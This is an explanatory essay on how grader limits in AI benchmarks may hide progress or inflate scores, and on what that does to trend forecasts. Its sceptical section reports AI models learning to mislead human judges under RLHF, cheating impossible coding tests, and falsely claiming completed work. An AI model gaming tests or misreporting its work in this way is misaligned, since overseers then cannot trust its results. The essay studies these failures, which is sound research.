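# Whether Grader Ceilings Hide Superhuman AI Progress and Make Forecasts Late

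## How AI systems are graded and how scores become forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI systems to compare them. Each system gets a score, usually the percentage of tasks it did well. A grader, which can be a person, a list of stored answers, a program or another AI model, decides whether a task was done well. Forecasters plot the scores by date and extend the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do some piece of work. In many benchmarks, the grader is a group of human experts or something that human experts wrote. If a grader gives no credit for work above its own level, scores level off once systems pass that level, while their ability goes on rising, and forecasts based on the scores may come out late. People disagree about how often this happens and whether it matters.

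GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, shows the problem on a small scale. Specialists wrote the questions and the answer key. Other specialists in the same fields checked the questions by trying to answer them, and matched the key 65% of the time on the complete set, according to one of the test's makers, writing on NYU's website. Most people now use a subset of 198 questions called Diamond, which keeps only questions on which the checkers either agreed with the key or had made a demonstrable mistake. The 65% is therefore only a rough comparison for Diamond, but the best systems score far above it. In *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a set of results from the testing firm Vals AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 scored 50% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scored 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95.45% in February 2026, missing nine questions. No model had beaten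 that by September, and Vals AI stopped running the test on new models. The score alone doesn't show whether the nine missed questions are hard or flawed.

### Kinds of grader

An expert panel reads the work and judges it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recounts that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the evaluators asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to help assess agents on research with no set answer. A panel can credit an approach that nobody foresaw, provided its members can follow it. Following an argument is usually easier than inventing it, so a panel can probably judge work some way beyond what its members could produce.

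An answer key fixes the experts' judgement in advance, which makes marking easy but means that the judgement cannot be reconsidered during marking. The key may be wrong, or the comparison may fail even when the key is right. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a less trivial case, in a question about the tension in a rope around three balls. The key had √6P/18, a model answered P/(3√6), and the marking program gave it zero, although the two expressions are equal.

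The usual grader for software is a test program, which runs the submitted code and checks how it behaves. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had an agent attempt changes to real software projects and then ran the tests that human developers had written for their own versions of those changes (*Research Update*, 2025). A test program can pass a solution that is better than the human one. But it checks only what its author thought of, so it may pass poor code. It may also fail good code if the author tied the tests too closely to one way of doing the job. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, had tests that were too narrow in this way. Programs can also grade work that no human has managed. For example, Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems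 that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check.

A model judge is an AI model that marks the answers of other models. It is cheap and can read free text, but it sometimes marks wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can rank the wrong one higher. Developers commonly tune and check model judges against human labels, so the limits of human graders tend to affect the judges' scores too.

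Proof checkers and outcome labels depend far less on anyone's opinion of the work. A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies every step of a formal proof, even one too long or strange for any mathematician to follow. Huxiu's Chinese press article *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that independent researchers and the Lean community confirmed the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, and a proof checker can't judge whether a theorem was worth proving.

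An outcome label is a grade based on what later happens. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a system that detects cancer on scans where no doctor can see it. The system is marked wrong when it is graded against doctors' labels. A year later, some of those patients have cancer that doctors can diagnose, which would show that the system was right about them, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to check. Games are easier to grade because chess engines can be rated by playing one another, and the rating has no fixed maximum.

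### Three causes of a flat curve

Successive new models can get nearly the same score on a test for any of three reasons. The test may have a grader ceiling, a score that no system can exceed because the grader fails to credit better work. It may have a task ceiling, which a system reaches when it has solved every task and which would exist even with a perfect grader. Or the models may have stopped improving or nearly stopped.

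A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems, whatever the cause. Akhtar and colleagues measure this with an index based on the top five scores on a test. They divide the gap between first and fifth by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they count as high saturation. The top five GPQA Diamond scores in Vals AI's list give about 0.97. Because the index doesn't show why scores are close together, Akhtar and colleagues reserve the word "saturated" for tests where the scores are also near the maximum the test allows. They call close scores alone "stagnation", which may end when better models arrive. They add that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and the systems have mastered the task.

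The score at which a benchmark plateaus is a poor guide to the cause, and even a low plateau may come from the grading rather than a real limit in the models. Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did no better. Ansari and colleagues, including Sous, had physicists work out their own answers to 56 of the 70 challenges. Graded against those answers, with the wording of the problems unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%. The researchers did not have the official answers, so they could not trace the difference question by question, and the 14 challenges they left out may have been harder. Even so, most of the apparent shortfall seems to have come from the grading.

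*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) hit a grader ceiling and a task ceiling within weeks of each other. It contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' answers on nearly 90% of them. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the researchers then gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra instead found subtle errors in the experts' work. The corrected score was 49 out of 50, which left the test almost no room to measure further progress. Suvrat Raju, the physicist who started the project, told Kagan-Kans, "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," and he plans no second version.

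### Missed credit, false credit and the measured score

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Missed credit is a correct answer marked wrong (a false negative), like the rope tension above. False credit is a wrong answer marked right (a false positive), as when broken code passes a thin set of tests. Let p be the true success rate of a system, b the share of its correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and a the share of its wrong answers that the grader marks right. The system collects marks for the correct answers that survive grading and for the wrong ones that slip through:

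measured score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for model judges. This identity can be written as a + p(1 − a − b), a straight line in p. If a + b is below 1, meaning that the grader does better than chance, the measured score rises with p, from a for a system that gets everything wrong to 1 − b, the grader ceiling, for a perfect system.

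In between, the grader shrinks the differences between systems' scores. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which overrates systems whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. With this judge, a real improvement of 40 points, from 50% to 90%, appears as a 24-point improvement, from 60% to 84%.

Solving the line's equation for p gives p = (measured score − a) / (1 − a − b), an adjustment that goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee and colleagues estimate a and b by having humans label a sample of the answers. Their method assumes that humans can tell which answers are correct, so it can correct for a judge that is worse than people, but it doesn't help when people are worse than the system being graded.

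On TheoPhysEval, a first score of nearly 90% implies a b of about 0.08, if we take the corrected 98% as the true rate and ignore false credit. This estimate relies on rechecking only the answers first marked wrong. Such a check can reveal missed credit but not false credit, so it can only raise a score.

The identity holds for any one system, but a and b can differ between systems. If better systems give more answers that experts wrongly reject, b rises with ability and the ceiling falls, as in Manheim's cancer example. A system can also sometimes score above 1 − b by learning the answer key's mistakes. For example, one GPQA question contained a wrong coefficient, but a physicist told the test's makers that test-takers could still work out the intended option. The GPQA maker writes that above the level of expert agreement, gains come increasingly from predicting question writers' errors.

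### From scores to a forecast

A trend forecast predicts future results by extending past measurements. The forecaster plots scores against release dates, fits a line, and finds the date when the line crosses a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Because percentages stop at 100, any steadily improving system will seem to slow down near the top. A common remedy is to convert each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which spreads out the two ends of the scale, so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. In percentage points, progress on GPQA Diamond was about one-sixth as fast in the ten months after November 2025 as in the 18 months before. In log-odds it was about half as fast, so a good part of the apparent slowdown came from the percentage scale. But converting to log-odds does not remove a grader ceiling. With b at 0.05 and no false credit, the measured value cannot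 exceed about 2.9, however good the system is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's true log-odds rise by exactly 1 each year, and that two graders score it.

| Year | True success rate | Measured, missed credit only (b = 0.1) | Measured, false credit only (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 81% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 92% |

The true rate passes 90% after 2.2 years. A forecaster who sees only the scores with missed credit, and fits a straight line to their log-odds, will predict 90% at about year 3.1, which is some ten months late. False credit has the opposite effect. The grader that gives it already scores the system above 90% by year 2, before the true rate reaches that level.

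Anyone who checks the late forecast against the same test will conclude that it was too early. The measured score is 86% at year 3.1 and will never reach 90%, because the ceiling is exactly 90%. Judging whether a forecast was late therefore requires the true success rate, or the closest estimate a better grader can provide. Forecasts can also be late for reasons unrelated to grading, such as progress speeding up after the forecaster drew the trend line.

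There are roughly three positions on how much grader limits hide progress and delay forecasts in practice. Manheim and others expect graders tied to human experts to hide superhuman ability. Measured progress would then flatten just as systems pass the experts, and forecasts that extend it would run late. Sceptics answer that gains nobody can check are often not real, and that what looks like hidden ability may be undeserved credit or skill at satisfying a particular grader. A third view, which Epoch AI's proposals partly support, is that grader limits matter little for forecasts because people can replace a test that no longer measures progress with tasks that are hard to do but easy to check.

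## The view that expert graders hide superhuman progress

Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans, and he argues that for many tasks nobody would know if a system reached that level. His main example is an imagined history of computer chess. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but couldn't compete with grandmasters. In Manheim's version, researchers track its successors by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. He thinks this would have worked for decades, because the grades would have put the programs in about the right order. It would have stopped working in the late 1990s, since the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. A decade after that, the grades would have been meaningless because every engine would have been stronger than its graders.

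Real chess avoided this problem because engines play one another. According to Manheim, the results showed that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to become far better than the best humans. A grandmaster who only played against the engines might not have been able to tell a slight advantage from an enormous one. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025) that it is easier to judge who won a chess game than how strong a single move was.

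Medicine has no such contest. When a cancer is one that no doctor can see on a scan, there is still later evidence of it, because some of the patients fall ill. Manheim's harder case is treatment. Suppose a system recommends a drug that doctors would normally rule out for a patient, but that would be safer and work better than the one they prefer. If the doctors refuse to prescribe it, nobody sees the outcome that would have proved the system right. A clinical trial could settle the question, but somebody would have to take the recommendation seriously enough to run one.

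Even good outcome data cover only what people let a system do. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already, because they get into fewer accidents than human drivers. But they keep to the speed limit, so the accident figures can't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. He expects people to notice superhuman ability in mathematics, where they can check the proofs, but he worries about the many fields that have neither contests nor proofs.

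In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke expects "rapid subjective improvement" in AI models until they match the person judging them, and then "an immediate plateau". He compares this to chess. He isn't a strong player and would lose to engines from the early 1980s, so without objective ratings, engines would seem to him to have stopped improving about then, although modern ones have roughly double the rating. He is writing about personal impressions, though, and thinks published test scores tend to overstate how good models are, because companies train towards the tests.

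This view is often confused with the looser idea that most people miss AI's progress because it happens in specialist work they never see. Lovely (2025) argued for that idea in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, citing test scores such as a rise from 4.4% to about 72% in a year on SWE-bench Verified. Manheim's concern is different because it is about progress that will not show up in test scores.

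### The argument in five steps

The argument has five steps, and each needs an assumption of its own.

1. Experts define the right answer, by grading the work or by writing the key. This assumes that nothing else settles the matter, such as an opponent, a proof checker or an outcome label, and that a right answer exists apart from what the experts think.
2. Systems reach the experts' level and go on improving. This assumes that learning from human work and human judgements doesn't hold a system to the human level.
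3. Experts mark the better work as equal to their own, or as wrong. This assumes that they can't recognise work much better than they could do themselves.
4. The measured curve flattens at about the experts' level. This assumes that the share of good work the graders miss grows as systems improve or as problems get harder.
5. Forecasts that extend the curve run late. This assumes that forecasters take the flat stretch for a slowdown in ability, and have no better measure to correct them.

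For some tasks, human opinion determines the right answer. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of understanding text, where a sentence has a certain meaning roughly because the average person takes it to have that meaning. A system that reads the sentence differently from everyone else is therefore not reading it better. Whether a patient has a tumour, however, doesn't depend on what radiologists think. For tasks like that, Cunningham makes the same point as Manheim, that if human labels serve as the truth, nobody will know when computers have surpassed the people who wrote them.

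Cunningham also explains how a system that learns by imitation could surpass the people it imitates. It can average out their random mistakes and combine their specialties. For example, a model trained on the labels of many radiologists, each working in their own area, can outperform any one of them across all those areas. It may also fill gaps between what different people know, find patterns that people overlooked, or use knowledge that experts apply but cannot state. Cunningham found little evidence of such superhuman performance in 2023, but AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve.

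How far a system must improve before it reaches a grader ceiling depends on whom it has to beat. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four meanings of "superhuman": better than the average person, the average expert, any single human, or all of humanity together. If a different specialist wrote each question and its answer, the test's ceiling is well above the level of any one expert. A system can outscore every one of those specialists on the whole test and still get full credit. It loses credit for a correct answer only where the specialist who wrote that question was wrong.

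Experts can also recognise better work than they can produce, up to a point. Cunningham describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although he cautions that the human writers may have had different instructions from the raters. Huyen compares grading a more capable model to a student marking the teacher's solution. Most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in PhD-level mathematics.

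In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" that AI could reach, in which today's methods of testing can no longer measure any significant improvement in the best models. Any one of four conditions would be enough: people can't reliably write hard enough questions, can't verify a proposed answer key, can't assess a whole answer, or can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one. They think proof checkers and other tools help but don't remove the problem, because people still have to understand the tools and state the problems correctly. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI raised a similar worry about work that takes weeks or months. People often disagree about whether a human colleague has done such work well, so they will struggle to grade an AI that does it.

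Apart from missed credit, a shortage of hard questions can flatten a curve even if every answer key is perfect. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this shortage by assuming that a question best separates the top systems when its difficulty is close to their ability. As systems improve, easy questions stop being informative, and only scarce, expensive experts can write replacements that are hard enough. This is a task ceiling, but it makes errors in the answer key matter more. If 10 of a test's 200 questions have wrong keys, those 10 make up at most a tenth of the questions the best systems miss when they miss 100, but could make up half when they miss only 20.

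### Which way a flawed key moves the score

Medical researchers have the same problem whenever they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The usual analysis assumes the older test is always right, so it counts every disagreement against the new test, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. A correct diagnosis can then count as an error, a risk that *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (2026) also describes. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) covers cases where both the new test and the reference depend on unreliable readings by experts. Estimates of the new test's accuracy are too low unless they are corrected for the experts' unreliability.

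A flawed reference doesn't always lower the score, however. Suppose the key is wrong on a share k of the questions. On the other questions it marks every answer correctly. On the faulty ones, let r be the chance that a system gives the truly right answer, and m the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

true success rate − measured score = k(r − m)

With k = 10%, r = 60% and m = 20%, the test score understates ability by 4 percentage points. If m is larger than r, the score overstates ability.

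Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a version of this for classification tasks. They distinguish a system's true accuracy from its agreement with human labels, which many earlier papers had treated as the same thing. They show that agreement can't exceed true accuracy if, on the items the humans got wrong, the system is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Using this bound and an upper limit on the humans' accuracy, they conclude that several models had very probably passed the average human annotator at judging the sentiment of a text and how two sentences relate logically.

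The condition is reasonable for a system that makes its own mistakes, but less safe for one trained on the judgements of the experts who wrote the key, because it may have learned their errors along with their knowledge. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* similarly explains that an imperfect reference can make a new test look worse or better, depending on whether the two tend to make the same errors on the same patients. Manheim's cancer detector has to detect something the radiologists miss, not just repeat their habits.

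### An answer key that is wrong on a third of the problems

To see how much delay missed credit could cause, suppose a system's true log-odds of success rise by 1 each year, starting from a success rate of 50%. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on a third of the problems, easy and hard alike, and that the system never gives any of the key's wrong answers. The system then gets credit for two-thirds of its correct answers.

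| Year | True success rate | Measured score | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 0.7 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 66% | 3.9 |

The last column gives the time since the true rate equaled the measured score. For example, at year 2.2 the system truly succeeds 90% of the time but scores 60%, which was its true success rate 1.8 years earlier. The lag keeps growing because the true log-odds have no upper limit, while the score can never pass 67%.

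Between true rates of 50% and 90%, the true log-odds rise by 2.2 and the measured log-odds by 1.1, so measured progress is exactly half as fast as true progress. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the two measured points will predict a score of 90% at about year 5.8, some 3.6 years after the system truly reached 90%. That prediction will never come true, because the measured score can't reach 90%.

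An error rate of one third is high for an answer key, but not absurd given how much a model's score on the physics test CritPt rose after Sous and his colleagues had it re-graded.

### Judges who usually can't see the difference

In many evaluations, people choose the better of two answers shown side by side instead of using an answer key, and many such choices are combined into a rating. The rating has no fixed maximum, but it can still hit a ceiling because it depends on the judges noticing which answer is better.

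Suppose one system is so much better that it deserves to win 90% of comparisons. On the Elo scale, where the gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of wins divided by losses, that is a lead of 382 points. Now suppose the judges can see the difference in only one case in five and guess in the rest. The better system wins 90% of the cases they understand and 50% of those they guess:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

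With these judges, the 382-point lead now looks like a lead of 56 points. Even a system that deserved to win every time would win only 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points.

If judges notice a fixed share of the differences, and every new system is as far ahead of the last as in this example, each will appear to gain about 56 points on its predecessor. The measured trend will be too shallow but steady. It will flatten only if judges notice a shrinking share of the differences. If they notice the difference between the next two systems in only one case in ten, the better one wins 54% of comparisons, a gain of 28 points. Goedecke's plateau is the extreme case, in which the judge notices no differences.

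A win rate doesn't show how good the judges were. If q is the share of comparisons a system deserves to win and v is the share in which the judges can see the difference, the measured win rate w satisfies

w − ½ = v(q − ½)

If the observed win rate w is 58%, the system's true win rate could equally be 58% with judges who notice every difference, or 90% with judges who notice only one difference in five and guess the rest of the time.

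The argument over OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was about this ambiguity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that human testers preferred it to the older GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three sets of comparisons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5* (2025), thought these win rates were not very high and the improvement was subtle. He also quotes Nathan Labenz, an AI commentator, who warned against underrating the 63% because it corresponds to a lead of almost 100 rating points, and the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70% to 30%.

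The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy then posted pairs of answers to five prompts, one from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model. The public preferred the older model's answer on four of them. Some commentators blamed the public's taste in writing. Mowshowitz, who had preferred the older model's answer on three of the five, called the result "super disappointing". He also wanted to see OpenAI's comparison without the queries that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible, since no judge could find much improvement there. The votes don't establish whether the voters judged poorly or the improvement was small.

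### When the curve would flatten

The table for the flawed answer key doesn't yet support the claim that measured progress flattens at the point where systems pass the experts. A constant error rate lowers scores from the start. When the system's true success rate is only 10%, its score is 7%, which already puts measured progress 0.4 years behind actual progress. The curve bends later, as the score approaches 67%, and the error rate alone sets that limit.

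Grading errors lower the experts' own scores too. If an expert's true success rate is 75%, and the answer key is wrong on a third of the problems regardless of who answers, the expert will score 50%. A system will then pass the expert at 50%, and its scores will level off there only if graders miss a growing share of good work as the problems get harder or the systems more skilled.

Difficulty can do this if experts' mistakes are mostly on the hardest problems, which seems likely. The table below compares two answer keys that are each wrong on a third of the problems. In one, the errors are spread evenly, and in the other, they are all on the hardest third. The system learns to solve the problems from easiest to hardest.

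| True success rate | Score, errors spread evenly | Score, errors on the hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 67% | 44% | 67% |
| 90% | 60% | 67% |
| 99% | 66% | 67% |

If the experts' errors fall on the hardest third of the questions, the score is exactly right until the system has solved every question the experts got right, and then it stops rising. Manheim and Goedecke describe this pattern. Real systems don't learn strictly from easiest to hardest, and what is hard for people is sometimes easy for AI, so a real curve would probably start to flatten earlier and more gradually.

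Some evidence suggests that grading gets less reliable as problems get harder, although it comes from model judges, not experts. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that a weaker and a stronger judge gave five models' answers to about 4,200 olympiad-level mathematics problems. For three of the models, the weaker judge's scores were about 3 points below the stronger judge's on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 7 to 12 points below on the hardest quarter. For the other two, the weaker judge's scores were slightly lower on the easiest problems but 2 to 4 points higher on the hardest. Hard problems therefore seem to make a weak judge less accurate, but not always stricter.

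Experts can also reject a larger share of right answers as systems improve, even on the same set of problems. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and experts reject 5% of its right answers, so it scores 76%. A later system is right 90% of the time, but it often departs from standard practice and experts reject 20% of its right answers, so it scores 72%. A forecaster would conclude from these scores that performance had declined when it had improved.

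The pattern of errors also affects which forecasts are late. If the errors are all on the hardest third, a forecaster who extends the trend in log-odds before systems reach 67% will correctly predict when true ability reaches 90%. That forecast will seem too early, because the test score stops at 67%. A forecaster who mistakes the flat stretch for a slowdown and redraws the line will be late. If the errors are spread evenly, even forecasts made before the score flattens will be late.

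Epoch AI notes in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a test can compare models only while they score somewhere in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through the middle very quickly. A forecaster who relies on a single test may have only a few results from before scores flattened, so it may be hard to tell whether the models slowed down or the grading stopped keeping up with them.

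## The view that gains nobody can check are often not real

Manheim imagines doctors who refuse an AI system's recommendation of a drug that would have worked better than the one they prefer. Sceptics ask how anyone could tell this from a case in which the system argues well for a drug that is a bad choice. In both cases the doctors see an unusual recommendation with a fluent explanation, and if nobody runs a trial, no outcome will show which case it was.

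Scores have the same ambiguity. A measured score of 76% could come from a system that is right 95% of the time, if experts reject a fifth of its right answers and accept none of its wrong ones. It could also come from a system that is right 60% of the time, if experts accept all its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones.

Sceptics often doubt that gains nobody can check are real, because developers train models partly on people's approval, and people approve of work that looks right. If the sceptics are correct, graders would err mostly by scoring work too high. Scores that depend on their judgement would rise faster than ability, and forecasts that extend those scores would give dates that are too early, not too late.

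### Why looking right may be no evidence

Approval is evidence only if graders approve of right work more often than wrong work. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express this with Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief after an observation. For a grader who rejects a share b of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, it gives

odds that accepted work is right = odds before grading × (1 − b) / a

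Good graders accept nearly every right answer, so the value of their approval as evidence depends mostly on how many wrong answers they also accept. If they accept 10% of wrong answers, their approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 10. If they accept 40%, it multiplies them by 2.5. If wrong answers pass as easily as right ones, even many approvals don't change the odds. Kamitani and Shirakawa think generative AI is pushing science toward that last case by making convincing work easy to produce, which they call "persuasion inflation".

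One of their examples is software that reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. Its image generator has learned what pictures usually look like, so it can produce a photorealistic picture even when the scan contributes almost nothing. Viewers are impressed by a match because they compare the picture with every image that could have appeared, although the generator would only have produced one of a few typical ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, an observer thinks a match would happen by chance one time in a million, when it would actually happen one time in 50. Sharper images and smoother prose make this mistake easier to make without adding any evidence.

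Kamitani and Shirakawa also apply a standard theorem of information theory. Once researchers have collected their data, neither polishing the result nor having an AI model grade it without any independent information can add information about whether it is true. A more careful reader can still get more out of what is already there, so the theorem limits presentation more strictly than it limits scrutiny.

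Training may make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that do research on AI safety. Much of this research has no clear criteria for success, and people judge it badly in systematic ways. Training penalizes mistakes that reviewers notice and rewards those they miss, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be unlike anything a human would do. For example, an AI doing this research might give a secret test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might not think to look there.

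### When the score rises and ability does not

False credit can create the appearance of progress by itself. Suppose a system's true success rate stays at 60% while the share of wrong answers that graders accept rises from 10% to 40%. With no missed credit, the score climbs from 64% to 76%:

60% + 40% × 10% = 64%

60% + 40% × 40% = 76%

If these scores are a year apart, a forecaster who extends the trend in log-odds will predict a score of 90% in another 1.8 years, although the system isn't improving. The forecast may even seem correct, because the score will reach 90% once graders accept three-quarters of the wrong answers, even though the system will still fail four times in ten.

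A more realistic case includes some real progress. Suppose the true success rate rises from 60% to 65% over the year while false credit rises as before. The score then goes from 64% to 79%, and the forecaster predicts that the system will reach 90% in about 1.2 years. At its true pace the system will need about 7.4 years, so the forecast is about six years early.

However, to make their case, the sceptics have to show more than that graders miss the surviving mistakes. The table below shows 100 answers before training and after two kinds of training.

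| | Right | Wrong, and graders notice | Wrong, and graders miss it | False-credit rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 36 | 4 | 10% | 64% |
| After training that fixes mistakes | 84 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 88% |
| After training that hides mistakes | 60 | 24 | 16 | 40% | 76% |

Training that fixes mistakes also raises the false-credit rate, because the four mistakes the grader misses become a larger share of those that remain. But the score and the true success rate both rise by 24 points, so measured progress matches true progress. It would be too fast only if the number of missed mistakes grew. A constant false-credit rate shrinks the measured gains between one system and the next.

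Persuasion can also inflate ratings from side-by-side comparisons. Suppose two systems are equally good, but persuasion sways judges toward one of them in a fifth of comparisons and they guess in the rest. The more persuasive system will win 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of 70 rating points. A far better system might get the same lead if judges seldom noticed the difference in quality.

### Models trained for approval

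The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will rate highly.

Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two training signals: people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and ratings of this task. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, after finding that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

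They then paid people to judge the answers, with a bonus for being correct. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to the story questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The true answers came from people without time limits for the story questions, and from a much larger set of tests for the programs.

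| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models were better at inventing evidence, keeping a wrong argument consistent and writing tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. The judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code but made more mistakes. With the task ratings, judges of the story questions were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

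These judges were fairly skilled but hurried, so the experiment shows false credit by judges somewhere between ordinary users and an expert panel. It also has a serious flaw. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that predicted ratings never saw the stories. When they reran the version with general preferences, the trained model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

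They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the predicted ratings rose too, so in this version training for approval made the model more truthful. They didn't repeat the human judging or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

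The original result may still be relevant to tasks that nobody can check. A rater who can't see the story is like an expert who can't test a claim, and with such raters the model learned to persuade. But the model couldn't see most of the story either, so it had little chance of learning to be right. A capable system working on a hard medical case might have that chance.

Later work suggests that the incentive is real, but doesn't settle how much of the apparent progress it explains. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% and increased four kinds of misleading language, including vague hedges and unsupported claims. However, it measured the answers' wording, not whether the system got better or worse at its tasks.

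Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two 2026 models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The developers could recognise a false success because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a grader may not be able to do so when a task is only very hard.

Ryan Greenblatt reports a similar experience from everyday use in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He thinks the apparent quality of AI output is improving faster than its actual quality, especially on work that is hard to check, and he mainly blames how developers grade such work in training. He often believed a project was going well and later discovered that it wasn't. Reviews by AI models could be surprisingly unreliable for judging progress, partly because attempts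 that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

His evidence is mostly personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. He gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year, if the tasks stayed about as hard relative to what the models could do. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that experts disagree about.

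### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that expert judges can give AI false credit. In an earlier experiment, specialists in language processing rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, without knowing which were which. This follow-up tested whether the AI's ideas led to better research.

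Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, each of whom spent about 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Twenty-four of the ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the main method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

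| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
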